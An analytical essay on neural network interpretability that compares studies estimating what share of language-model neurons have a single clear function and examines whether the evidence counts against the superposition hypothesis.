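The 1.7% is from the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 explained neurons in GPT-2. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research lab Transluce, builds on that project and describes its method. GPT-4 received passages as lists of tokens, each with the neuron's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote an explanation. Another prompted copy of GPT-4, called the simulator, then read the explanation and predicted the activation on each token of new passages. The score measured how closely the predictions matched the real activations.

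Choi and colleagues use the correlation between the two, which is 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose the explanation is "boats and harbours", but the neuron also responds to days of the week:

| Token | Real activation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 |
| old | 1 | 0 |
| boat | 10 | 9 |
| left | 0 | 1 |
| the | 0 | 0 |
| harbour | 6 | 8 |
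| on | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 10 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.96 for the first six tokens but falls to 0.62 when the last two are added. The 2023 score could therefore penalise an explanation for missing a second job, if that job appeared in the test passages. The test on 200 neurons has no such penalty.

A side could also easily fail for reasons unrelated to the neuron. Choi and colleagues had a language model write five explanations for the positive side of one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The best one, which described word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB", scored 0.86. The others scored 0.28, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01. A researcher who had asked for only one explanation would probably have concluded that the neuron followed no clear pattern.

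On a sample of neurons from the same model, human experts' descriptions scored 0.55 on average, compared with 0.61 for automated ones. Since even expert descriptions average only about half the maximum score, a low score is weak evidence that a neuron has no clear function.

Because scores depend so much on the explanation, the 1.7% is best read as the share of GPT-2's neurons that one early automated system could explain. The share with a clear function could have been much higher.

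In the 2023 Anthropic paper by Bricken and colleagues, a rater tried to form a hypothesis about each neuron and scored it on a rubric. The median score was 0, which means the rater had no hypothesis for at least half of the neurons.

Bricken and colleagues used the rubric to compare neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the same model. This comparison is fairer than the one with the 2026 audit because the model and the rubric stayed the same. But a score of 0 means that no pattern was found, and there may still have been one. Olah and colleagues found no pattern in the cat-and-car neuron, and Cammarata now thinks it had one.

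### Why 1.7% didn't become 90%

Nearly everything about the studies changed between the 1.7% in 2023 and the 90% in 2026:

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Anthropic, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | A one-layer model with 512 neurons | Qwen3-32B, with 64 layers |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron side |
| Judge | GPT-4, as explainer and simulator | A human rater | Not specified |
| Criterion | How well an explanation predicts activations | Points for a hypothesis, out of 14 | Number of main jobs, and whether they are related |
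| Result | About 1.7% interpretable | Median score of 0 | About 90% with one main job |

The two criteria can give different results for the same neuron. If a neuron has two unrelated jobs and an explanation describes both perfectly, it would score very well on OpenAI's test, but the audit wouldn't count it as having one main job. A neuron with one subtle job could fail OpenAI's test and pass the audit. Leiphone notes that by "clean" Cammarata doesn't mean that each neuron does only one thing, so the essay's broader argument doesn't require the two criteria to match.

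Judging sides instead of whole neurons matters in a similar way. Choi and colleagues were already describing positive and negative activations separately in 2024. One of their neurons fires positively in texts about the east, such as the eastern Sierra and the east coast, and negatively in texts about the Pacific Northwest. Someone judging each side separately could write two simple labels without noticing the contrast between the regions.

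To find out where the increase came from, Goodfire could run the 2026 audit on GPT-2 and score explanations of Qwen3-32B's neurons with the 2023 method. If 85% of GPT-2's neuron sides had one main job, most of the change would be due to tools and criteria, and GPT-2 would have been fairly clean in 2023 as well. If only 20% did, newer models would really be easier to read. Cammarata credits both "better tools and modern models".

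### Judges who are too generous and tools that miss the point

A judge can be wrong by finding a single job in a side that is really a mixture, or by missing a side's single job and calling the side a mixture.

The final step of the agent procedure, revision, could encourage the first mistake. Suppose an agent proposes "Trump", then finds that the neuron fires on a senator's speech and changes the description to "American conservatives". When it finds that the neuron also fires on a British election, it changes the description to "politics". An agent that can always widen its description will never have to report a second job, even though looking for counterexamples should make an audit stricter. This is one way the earlier worry about finding a connection between anything and anything could come true.

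Testing the description "politics" on new positive examples would show that it is too broad, because most political texts wouldn't fire the neuron. The audit would avoid such descriptions if it rejected those that failed this test, but Cammarata doesn't report whether it did.

An agent's instructions also affect how many jobs it reports. An agent told to name a side's job starts by assuming that the side has only one job. Liu and colleagues built their agents on the opposite assumption. For the same side, the first agent might report one job and theirs might report three, as with the neuron for college towns.

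The Titanic tool made the second kind of mistake by reading only the text before each firing. In a related case, the automated description of Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron came from Choi and colleagues' method, which has a model explain the highest-activating passages, but the connection between those passages is the word that the neuron adds.

*Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a study of how to evaluate neuron explanations, notes that explaining what a neuron does to a model's output will require different tests from explaining what makes the neuron fire. Both of Cammarata's tests examine what makes a neuron fire, since the agents write text and measure the activation. To test whether a neuron's function is to add "John", researchers also have to change its activation and see whether "John" becomes more or less likely.

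Giving the judge more information would fix the Titanic mistake. A tool could read the words after each firing, the neuron's output vector and its connections. But each of these also gives a generous judge another place to find a coincidence, so adding them could increase that kind of mistake.

How much this matters depends on how often the judge makes each mistake. Suppose a judge correctly recognises 98% of the sides that have one main job, and reports 90% overall. The true share then depends on how often the same judge finds one main job in a side that doesn't have one:

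| How often the judge wrongly finds one main job | True share with one main job |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 30% | 88% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 80% | 56% |

Even if the judge were wrong about half of the sides without one main job, the true share would be above 80%. The audit's broad conclusion can hold if the judge is fairly generous, but not if it is extremely generous. Accounting for jobs the judge missed raises the estimate of the true share. If the judge recognised only 92% of the sides with one main job and was wrong about 10% of the others, the true share would be about 98%.

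The auditors could measure both rates by including cases with known answers. OpenAI's 2023 project included "neuron puzzles" with known correct descriptions, and Choi and colleagues used 19 of them as examples for their own explainer. The auditors could write similar puzzles, some with one job and some with two unrelated jobs, and hide them among the real sides. For borderline cases, such as closely related idioms in two languages, they could let judges accept more than one answer and report how often judges did so.

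### The labelling study from outside Goodfire

On 28 November 2026, inneratom-ai announced an independent labelling study to test the 90% claim and promised to post the results on the forum LessWrong "soon". No results appeared to be out by 5 December. The announcement doesn't include the model used, the number of labels or the rule for whether a neuron passes.

The study's judging rule will matter most. If it scores how well one description predicts activations, the study will be closer to OpenAI's 2023 test than to the audit, and a result of 40% wouldn't contradict Cammarata's. To test his 90% figure directly, the judges would have to count the main jobs on each side, using a stated cutoff for weak firings. The study would also need some planted mixtures to show how lenient the judges are.

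## What Goodfire's November paper tested

Goodfire's fullest account of how it studies neurons is *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published on 10 November 2026, less than four weeks after the essay. The five researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, while the October figure is for Qwen3-32B, a dense model, so the paper does not replicate that figure. It does explain the group's method and report what they found with it in a related model.

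Tigges and colleagues list three ways neurons could have turned out to be unreadable. Single neurons might rarely have a role of their own, in which case groups of neurons, or directions, would be the meaningful units. Each neuron might fire strongly on such varied inputs that no short description covers them. Or descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron fires and how strongly. They tested the first by removing weak activations, which raised the loss by 2.9%. They tested the second by sorting each neuron's firings into modes, and the third by having language models make predictions from written descriptions.

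### From firings to modes

A mode is a cluster of a neuron's firings that play the same computational role. For each firing, meaning one neuron on one token, the researchers trace which earlier neurons drove the activation and which later neurons used the output. These neurons and their connections are the firing's subcircuit. The researchers then cluster firings with similar subcircuits into modes.

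The upstream half is fairly easy to trace. A neuron's gate and up readings are weighted sums of the residual stream, which is the sum of what earlier parts of the model added to it. So, apart from a rescaling step, each reading splits into one contribution from each earlier part.

The downstream half is harder, because the neuron's output passes through later nonlinear functions before it affects anything. Researchers usually estimate its effect from a slope. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, another Goodfire paper, score a neuron's influence on the predicted token like this:

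influence = | activation × slope of the token's log probability with respect to the activation |

If the activation is 4 and the slope is 0.05, the influence is 0.2. Removing the neuron should multiply the token's probability by about e^(−0.2), or 0.82, lowering it from 50% to 41%. This is an estimate, since the slope can change as the activation falls to zero. Finding a subcircuit requires a similar estimate for each later neuron that might use this neuron's output.

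A neuron always writes along the same line, but later neurons can use its output differently in different contexts. For example, it might raise the up reading of a hundred later neurons every time it fires, but only those with open gates would pass the signal on. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If that also holds in the Qwen model, a neuron's modes may differ more often in what drives the neuron than in what its output means.

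### A Colorado neuron with a rare second mode

In an appendix, Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for "Tornado". The table uses invented numbers to show how the method could separate the Colorado firings from the Tornado ones. Each row is one firing. The middle columns show how much two groups of earlier neurons contributed to it, and the last two show how much it affected two groups of later neurons.

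| Text before the firing | From Colorado place names | From storm words | To "Colorado" neurons | To "Tornado" neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a brewery in Boulder, | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| the ski slopes of Aspen, | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| the sirens warned of a | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Cosine similarity is a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers match in pattern, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical patterns. The first two rows, Boulder and Aspen, have a similarity of 0.99, while the third row, sirens, has similarities of 0.17 and 0.20 to them. Almost any clustering program would group Boulder with Aspen and leave out the sirens.

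In real cases, someone has to decide how similar two subcircuits must be to count as one mode. If Boulder and Aspen reached the neuron through entirely different earlier neurons, a strict threshold would count them as separate modes. So the number of modes depends on a choice, as the number of jobs does. But the researchers can make this choice once and apply it to every neuron, which is an advantage over an auditor who reads the passages and then decides how broadly to interpret a description.

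The method doesn't settle whether the neuron's response to "Tornado" derives from its response to "Colorado". An auditor could connect the two through spelling, since both words end in "-ado", or through weather, since Colorado gets a lot of tornadoes. If the link is spelling, the neuron should also respond a little where "avocado" or "desperado" comes next. If the link is weather, it should respond more where "hailstorm" comes next than where "avocado" does. If it responds to none of these words, "Tornado" is probably a second, unrelated use of the neuron.

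Clustering alone would give this neuron two modes, no matter how rare the second is. Tigges and colleagues also consider how much each mode matters causally. One way to measure this is to add up the effects of all firings in each mode. Suppose the neuron fires strongly 990 times for Colorado with an average effect of 0.2, and 10 times for "Tornado" with an average effect of 0.3. The totals are 198 and 3, so the Colorado mode accounts for 98.5% of the total effect.

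That is a fair summary of what the neuron does across a corpus. But it would mislead someone trying to explain why the model predicted "Tornado" in a particular weather report, where only the rare mode matters and each of its firings has a larger effect than a typical Colorado firing. Which mode is the main one also depends on the corpus. If storm warnings were 100 times as common, "Tornado" would be the main mode, with a total of 300 compared to 198 for Colorado.

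### One mode, mostly one, or several

Tigges and colleagues distinguish between neurons with one mode, neurons with mostly one, and neurons with several. They report that most have either a single mode or one that is "overwhelmingly causally significant". Where several modes matter, they found only a small number, which they could make sense of with their methods.

testingthewaters explains a mode as a context in which the neuron fires together with a reason for firing there, which is a helpful way to think of it. But the same summary says that most neurons have only one such grouping, and this is stronger than the result. The majority includes neurons like the Colorado one, which have other modes that carry little weight.

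The abstract gives no percentage for this majority, which could be 55% or 95%. At 55%, nearly half of the neurons would have several modes that matter, and a researcher following a computation through ten neurons would almost certainly encounter at least one of them. At 95%, there would be a 60% chance that each of the ten had one dominant mode, if the neurons were independent.

The share would also mean little if the method found one dominant mode in almost anything. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random directions as baselines. These directions are mixtures of neurons, and nobody expects the mixtures to serve a particular function.

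Suppose a direction mixes 100 neurons equally and each neuron has one job. The direction will fire most strongly when one of those neurons fires hard, so its strong firings can have up to 100 different causes. A sound clustering method should find many modes in it, with none dominant. If the method found one dominant mode in most random directions too, the clustering would be too coarse to reveal anything about neurons.

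Such checks are useful because sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, can produce features with description scores similar to those from trained models. The abstract doesn't give a result for the random directions, although comparing their scores with the neurons' scores would be the best test of whether the judges are too generous.

Even a large gap would leave some doubt, because a mixture of 100 neurons is an easy comparison. A neuron with three unrelated uses would look coherent next to it. A harder test would mix just two real neurons from the same layer, such as one for Colorado and one for tax law. The method should find both modes. Mixing them at 99 to 1 would also show whether it can detect a use as rare as "Tornado". If it can't, some of the neurons with "one mode" may have rare modes that the clustering missed.

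### Single neurons and groups

Ablating weak activations is a poor test of the first possibility, that single neurons rarely have a role of their own. It shows that the model can do without most activations, but the remaining ones could still matter only in combination.

Shilov and colleagues provide more direct evidence, though from Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded which neurons had the most influence on each of ten million prompts and looked for groups that kept appearing together. One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, favours words that start with a vowel after "an". Given the words "Diagnostic services play an", the model predicts "essential" with a probability of 75%. Without the six neurons, its top prediction is "crucial".

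On a random sample of prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons changed the probability of the model's first choice by 0.42 on average, from a starting average of 0.57. Removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. The researchers then kept these six, plus four neurons that are important on a large share of all prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers. This changed the probability by only 0.08.

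But removing any one of the six had almost no effect. Shilov and colleagues compare the neurons to redundant voters, because the prediction changes only after several are removed. This is partly encouraging for reading neurons one at a time, since all six seem to push the same way and a label for one would help with the others. The group is still the better unit for explaining why the model chose "essential", because no single neuron was needed.

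It is less clear how common such groups are. Groups of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. The other prompts may depend on computations spread over many more neurons, or the search may have missed their groups. In either case, a neuron's having a dominant mode doesn't imply that it can explain a prediction by itself.

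### Telling firing passages from random ones

Tigges and colleagues had research agents run experiments on each neuron and write a description of it. They then tested the descriptions. In the detection test, a language model judge read a description and a passage and predicted whether the neuron would fire. The judge was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text.

Random text is an easy contrast because it is rarely about anything close to the neuron's subject. Suppose a neuron fires only for Colorado, but its description is "the United States", which is far too broad. If one random passage in ten is about the United States, the judge will be right about all of the firing passages and nine-tenths of the random ones. With equal numbers of each, the description scores 95%. If the random passages were replaced with passages about Utah, Wyoming and New Mexico, the same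 description would score 50%, no better than guessing.

The agents probably wrote better descriptions than that, since near misses seldom fired the neurons in the 200-neuron test DeepTech reported. But a 95% score against random text can't show how specific the descriptions were.

Detection is also weak at revealing when a description omits a neuron's second mode. Suppose the Colorado neuron's description left out "Tornado", and one firing in 100 came from that mode. A judge who was otherwise perfect would misjudge one firing passage in 100 and score 99.5%. If the test instead drew its firing passages equally from each mode, the judge would miss half of them and score 75%.

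A score of 95% on a balanced test also overstates how reliable the judge's predicted firings would be in ordinary text when strong firings are rare. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong about 5% of passages of each kind. In 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would predict about 51 firings, about 50 of them false alarms. This matters to anyone who hopes to use descriptions to predict where a neuron will fire without running the model, though it has little to do with whether the neuron has one job.

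For comparison, 100 neurons from the specially designed model in *Sparse Transformer* averaged 86.6% on a similar sorting test. That was 43% higher than the score of an ordinary dense model with the same loss, which therefore scored about 61%. Goodfire's 95% is far above 61%, although its model wasn't designed to be readable either. The two tests used different models, passages and ways of writing descriptions, so much of the difference may be due to the agents.

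Researchers in the same study also examined 20 random neurons by hand, and each one responded to something specific, such as planning verbs, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. A neuron can look clean to a person and still get an imperfect score, because the judge relies on a description of the neuron, and the judge's mistakes may come from that description.

Tigges and colleagues also ran a test called mode classification. Judging by its name, it involves deciding which of a neuron's modes a given firing belongs to. That would be harder than detection, because all of the passages make the neuron fire, so a broad description of the neuron wouldn't help. It would also be more relevant to how many functions the neuron has. The abstract includes the 95% for detection but no score for mode classification.

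### Replacing a neuron with its description

The simulation test is more demanding. The researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse. A simulator used the neuron's description to predict its activation on each token, and the researchers measured how much of the damage these predicted activations could undo. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, the predicted activations undid 73% of the reversible damage.

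Suppose the model's loss on some texts is 2.000, and removing the neuron raises it to 2.010. Suppose also that putting back only the neuron's real strong activations would lower the loss to 2.002. If the researchers use this reduction of 0.008 as the ceiling, a simulator that achieves 73% of it lowers the loss to about 2.004. That undoes 58% of the total increase. The 73% figure is higher because it leaves out the effect of the neuron's weaker activations.

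This test has two advantages over the correlation score from 2023. It counts mistakes only to the extent that they affect the model's predictions, and it requires the simulator to identify the individual tokens on which the neuron fires. The explanation "the United States" might pass the detection test, but a simulator that used it would switch the neuron on throughout a text about Ohio and could make the model's predictions worse overall.

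The result would be more informative alongside the score of a simulator that always gave the same value, because a constant would restore any steady background contribution from the neuron.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that removing twelve selected neurons cut the model's margin for its answer by 27%, and the neurons passed the usual comparison with random ones. But replacing their activations with activations from other questions had almost no effect. The model's answer depended on those neurons, but there was no sign that it depended on their activations being specific to the question. A simulation of these neurons might therefore have scored well even if it used a description of the wrong subject.

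This is less of a worry for a neuron that is nearly inactive on most tokens, because a constant value would be wrong almost everywhere. Tigges and colleagues' other results suggest that many neurons in their model are like this. Giving the simulator another neuron's description would show whether the score depends on the descriptions. If the score fell from 73% to about zero, it does.

The redundancy that Shilov and colleagues found could also affect the result. Removing one of the six "an" neurons barely changes the prediction, so there is little damage to restore, and the percentage restored could be mostly noise. If the simulation test favoured neurons whose removal does measurable damage, its result would apply more to unusual neurons that are hard to replace than to typical ones.

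### Beating the corpus

In the third published test, text written from descriptions produced higher activations than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Like Cammarata's earlier blind test, it can't reveal when a description omits a second function.

A description can also pass the test by naming good examples of what a neuron responds to while missing what they have in common. For instance, an artist given only the 2020 description of the cat-and-car neuron could have produced pictures that excited it strongly, even if Cammarata is right that it really responds to pointed shapes.

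Text written to push a neuron past its previous maximum may also be unlike anything the model normally reads. A writer who knows that a neuron tracks Colorado can put Denver, Boulder, Aspen, Pueblo and the Broncos into a single sentence. The neuron might then fire at twice its previous maximum because several earlier neurons all push it at once, which they rarely do in real text. This is good evidence that the description has the subject right, but weaker evidence about ordinary firings, where each of those cues usually appears alone.

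### How this compares with 90%

The November results sound like the October estimate, but the two studies count different things:

| | October audit | November paper |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-32B, dense | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, mixture of experts |
| Unit | Neuron side | Neuron |
| What is counted | Main jobs | Modes, with attention to causal weight |
| Main result | About 90% have one main job | The majority have one mode or one dominant mode |
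| Remainder | About 7% have two related jobs and 2 to 4% are not yet understood | A small number of modes that matter |

Some neurons would do better in Cammarata's October audit than in Goodfire's November test. The neuron for capital cities and Santa Claus, for example, could pass the audit as two clean sides. If Tigges and colleagues cluster firings from both sides together, the same neuron has two modes, and neither dominates unless one side accounts for nearly all the firings.

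Other neurons would do better on the November paper's test than in the October audit. If 98% of a neuron's causal effect came from Colorado and 2% from tax law, one mode would clearly dominate, as the November test requires. But an October auditor who noticed the tax law should have hesitated to put the neuron in the main category, which covers a single job with small related offshoots, because tax law isn't related to Colorado.

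"The majority" could therefore mean well below 90%, perhaps 60%, without contradicting Cammarata. A share of 90% also wouldn't confirm the October figure, because some of the dominant modes could occur alongside small, unrelated modes.

The difference in models adds to the uncertainty. If routing makes expert neurons look more selective in this model, as inneratom-ai found in two others, it could also keep some of their modes from appearing. Neurons in Qwen3-32B, which has no router, may well have more modes.

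Tigges and colleagues are also more cautious than the essay's headline figure might suggest. They write that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic", and they devote two case studies to how the model distinguishes a neuron's different meanings. They claim that a neuron's important firings have a small set of functions that a short description can capture. If some neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are polysemantic, some in Qwen3-32B probably are too, and the October audit's last 2 to 4% may include some of their sides.

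## Whether the result counts against superposition

Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B is one piece of a larger argument about superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons. In outline, Cammarata reasons like this:

1. A network that ran out of neurons and resorted to superposition would put unrelated features in the same neuron, simply because they rarely interfere.
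2. Few neurons are mixtures of that kind. When a neuron has several uses, they are mostly related.
3. So superposition is the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to have several jobs.
4. So researchers can study a network's own neurons without first untangling them with a second model.

The estimate for Qwen3-32B supports only the claim that arbitrary mixtures are rare. Cammarata draws the conclusion about superposition most firmly for InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and presents the whole essay as a working hypothesis.

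### The evidence from image models

According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are messy because the model has too few of them. But Cammarata's improvements to InceptionV1 made its last layer readable without making the model larger. If a shortage of neurons had caused the mess, a better architecture shouldn't have cleared it up.

This is probably the best evidence in the essay, but it has a gap. Cammarata says that architectural problems made the later layers of the original network "overflow". One would expect superposition in a layer that has to carry more than it has room for. The improved network has residual connections, so its last layer no longer has to pass on everything by itself. The change may have removed the pressure on those neurons, in which case the result doesn't show how a network behaves under that pressure.

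Cammarata's reinterpretation of the car circuit in *Zoom In* addresses superposition more directly. One layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, and the next layer seemed to spread its signal over neurons that mainly detect dogs. In 2020, Olah and colleagues suggested this was a way to save neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, so a later layer could still distinguish them.

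Storing a car in dog neurons only works if something later in the network reads the car back out. Suppose a car sets four dog neurons to (1, 1, 0, 0), while one breed of dog sets them to (1, 0, 1, 0) and another to (0, 1, 0, 1). A later neuron that adds the first two values and subtracts the other two gets 2 for the car and 0 for either breed, so it would detect cars even though all its inputs look like dog neurons.

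Cammarata now reports that nothing in InceptionV1 reads the combination. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, so the front of a car excites them for the same reason a dog's face does. Cammarata calls this ordinary generalization and composition, and knows of no other published circuit with the required structure.

Losing this example counts heavily against the hypothesis, because the idea was introduced with this circuit, which Cammarata helped find. The lack of a second example counts less. Researchers would find such a circuit by tracing connections between individual neurons, and most of the field had stopped doing that by about 2023.

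Cammarata also cut a layer from 480 neurons to 10, and the ten neurons learned coarser concepts. If networks made up for a shortage of neurons by mixing unrelated features, a layer this small should have been full of mixtures. Cammarata saw the same pattern in image models across a 300-fold range of sizes. A small network has one neuron that covers many kinds of car, while a larger network has several neurons for specific kinds.

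This counts against the idea that networks always respond to a shortage of neurons by mixing. But ten neurons are a poor place to look for superposition, because it relies on the many nearly perpendicular directions in a large space. On a scale where 0 means two directions are perpendicular and 1 means they lie along the same line, at most 11 directions in ten dimensions can all overlap by 0.1 or less, compared with more than 30,000 in 480 dimensions. So the cut from 480 neurons to ten removed most of the network's opportunity for superposition. Superposition is still possible in small spaces, since the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored more than two features in two dimensions when the features were rare. A cut from 480 neurons to 200 would be a fairer test.

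### Superposition that would pass the audit

The argument assumes that superposition would produce neurons that look like arbitrary mixtures. There are at least three ways in which it might not.

One is to store two features in a single neuron with opposite signs, an arrangement that also appeared in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks. Let A and B be 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent. The neuron and its later readers would compute

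activation = A − B, reading of A = ReLU(activation), reading of B = ReLU(−activation).

If only A is present, the activation is 1 and the readings are 1 and 0. If only B is present, the activation is −1 and the readings are 0 and 1. If both are present, they cancel and the network loses both. This arrangement is superposition by the usual definition, because two features share one dimension. In an audit of neuron sides, the neuron would count as having two clean sides. The neuron for capital cities and Santa Claus may be a real example.

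If every side in Qwen3-32B represented its own unrelated feature, the model would represent about 3.3 million features with 1.64 million neurons, and 100% of sides would pass the audit as clean. However, this kind of superposition can at most double a layer's capacity, and labelling both sides of each neuron is enough to separate the features. It counts against the claim that networks don't use superposition, but hardly against the claim that people can read neurons.

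A network could also combine features that are related. Suppose a layer has one neuron for Colorado, one for capital cities and one for football. Denver makes the first two fire, and the Denver Broncos make the first and third fire. A later neuron can detect Denver by responding when the Colorado and capital-city neurons fire together. Twenty such neurons form 190 pairs, so the layer could represent far more things than it has neurons, and a person could still name what each neuron responds to.

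Whether this counts as superposition depends on the definition. It might count if the definition requires only more features than neurons. Cammarata would presumably call it composition, and it differs from the problem that led researchers away from neurons, because if you know that a neuron is about Colorado, you can infer a lot about its other uses. But it does mean that a feature can be a direction across several neurons even when each neuron has a clear function.

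The remaining possibility is that superposition mostly affects weak firings. If a network spreads a feature of strength 1 evenly over 100 neurons, each neuron's activation changes by only 0.1, because 100 × 0.1² = 1. If a neuron's main feature produces activations near 1, an auditor who reads only activations above half the maximum would see that feature and miss the spread-out one.

Goodfire's ablation experiment is some evidence against this. Tigges and colleagues removed the great majority of expert activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with little harm, so features hidden in weak firings can't matter much to ordinary prediction in that model. The same result in Qwen3-32B, the model Cammarata audited, would be much more convincing.

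Messy neurons don't prove superposition either. Lawrence Chan's *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* (2024) treats polysemanticity as something researchers observe and superposition as one hypothesis about its cause. One of Chan's examples is a small network that multiplies two numbers, x and y. A natural way to do this is

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

For x = 3 and y = 2, this gives 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. Some neurons in such a network respond to x + y and others to x − y, so a researcher who varies one input at a time will find that these neurons respond to both x and y. They look polysemantic, although the network has only two quantities to represent and plenty of room for them. Some of the 2 to 4% of sides that Cammarata and colleagues don't yet understand could be of this kind. Chan still thought that superposition probably caused a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity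 seen in practice, and had no demonstration of the alternatives in a real model.

### What the Anthropic Fellows study found

Shone and Dunlap, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, provide the best outside support for Cammarata. They studied what a neuron contributes to the model's output, not only what makes it fire. They interpreted the neurons' output vectors with a tool called the J-lens and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

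A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, which supports the claim that arbitrary mixtures are rare. This evidence is especially useful because it doesn't depend on whether an auditor can think of something that the passages in a list have in common.

But the finding only covers features that a neuron expresses at once. A neuron that stores one feature on its positive side and an unrelated one on its negative side never expresses them together, so it could pass both this test and the audit.

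Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This matters for the claim that researchers can read networks directly, because they can use one label to follow a neuron's contribution through much of the network. If a vector meant "John" in layer 10 and something else in layer 20, a label would be useful only for tracing the next step or two.

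The many neurons behind a fact generally represent related concepts, which also helps readability, but we can't tell from this whether the model uses superposition. We would see the same result if the model stored Denver as a combination of Colorado and capital-city neurons, or if it stored the fact as a direction across many neurons that represented related concepts.

The study makes it more plausible that neurons in language models are readable. It does not settle whether the residual stream, which all these neurons write to, holds more features than it has dimensions.

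### Superposition outside the neurons

Even an audit that found every neuron clean wouldn't settle whether Qwen3-32B uses superposition. Each neuron adds its output vector to a residual stream with 5,120 entries. At most 5,120 vectors can all be perpendicular to each other in that space, and the model has 320 times that many neurons, so their output vectors have to overlap.

Overlap alone isn't superposition, because the neurons might write only a few thousand different things, with many repeating each other. But the more distinct outputs researchers identify, the harder it is to fit them all into 5,120 dimensions without superposition. If nearly every neuron wrote something different, that would be evidence for superposition in the residual stream, even though each neuron had a simple label.

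Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model that is using nearly all of its capacity, but not in its MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise, that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream, and that correcting the errors probably isn't worthwhile. Linsefors also cites results from VPD, a method for breaking a model's weights into parts, in which the MLPs had fewer active parts than neurons.

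A rough calculation shows why noise is a serious constraint. In 5,120 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√5,120, or 0.014. Suppose a later neuron reads a signal of strength 1 while N unrelated neurons write in random directions with the same strength. The noise is then about 0.014 × √N, which equals the signal when N reaches 5,120. With the 98,000 neurons per token that an auditor would count as firing strongly at the 3rd and 97th percentiles, the noise would be more than four times the signal.

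Real models evidently avoid this, perhaps because most firings are much weaker than the important ones or because groups of neurons push in the same direction, as the six neurons that favour a vowel after "an" do. Either way, the residual stream already has this much interference, so training probably discourages adding more in the neurons.

Linsefors agrees with Cammarata about neurons but doesn't conclude that superposition is a mistake. Linsefors also doubts that superposition is a very useful concept in practice, which is closer to the spirit of Cammarata's essay.

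### Connections that no one intended

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, shows how superposition in the residual stream makes it harder for researchers to read a network's connections.

The study's model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a residual stream with 256 entries and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Each token has an input vector, which enters the stream when the model reads the token, and an output vector, which determines how strongly the model predicts that token next. The dot product of one token's input vector and a second token's output vector gives the direct connection from the first to the second. The researchers call this a virtual weight because the model never stores it as a separate number.

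There are 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, direct connections of this kind, but the two sets of vectors contain only about 2.1 million numbers. Training therefore can't set every connection independently. When it strengthens a useful connection, it also changes others, and some of those become large without being useful.

The researchers call useless or harmful connections interference weights. They found a clear case while studying how the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a neurotransmitter. The right token after "IN" is "E", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

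The researchers estimated how much each connection changes the model's output probabilities. Someone who ranked connections by size would put "utions" first and try to explain it, but its estimated effect is about a thousand times smaller than those of the most effective connections from "IN", mainly because other parts of the model outweigh it. Ranked by effect, "E" rises to second, behind "T", which follows "IN" even more often.

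For the whole model, they calculated about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.1, which lowers that probability by about 10%. So most connections are dispensable, but the useful ones still outnumber the original model's parameters. Useful and harmful connections occur at every size, so no simple size cutoff separates them.

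The researchers replaced the model's neurons with learned features because they considered the neurons polysemantic, an assumption Cammarata disputes. But the connection from "IN" to "utions" runs from one token to another through the residual stream without passing through a neuron, so it would exist even if every neuron were monosemantic.

The same thing can happen between neurons. In a transformer with several layers, an earlier neuron's connection to a later one also depends on how their vectors overlap in the residual stream. Two neurons with correct, unrelated labels could have a large connection that does nothing on real text. How common this is in Qwen3-32B is unknown, though a stream with 5,120 entries has more room to keep vectors from overlapping than one with 256. A researcher who reads its connections directly will still have to check which ones matter.

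### The critics and Cammarata's answers

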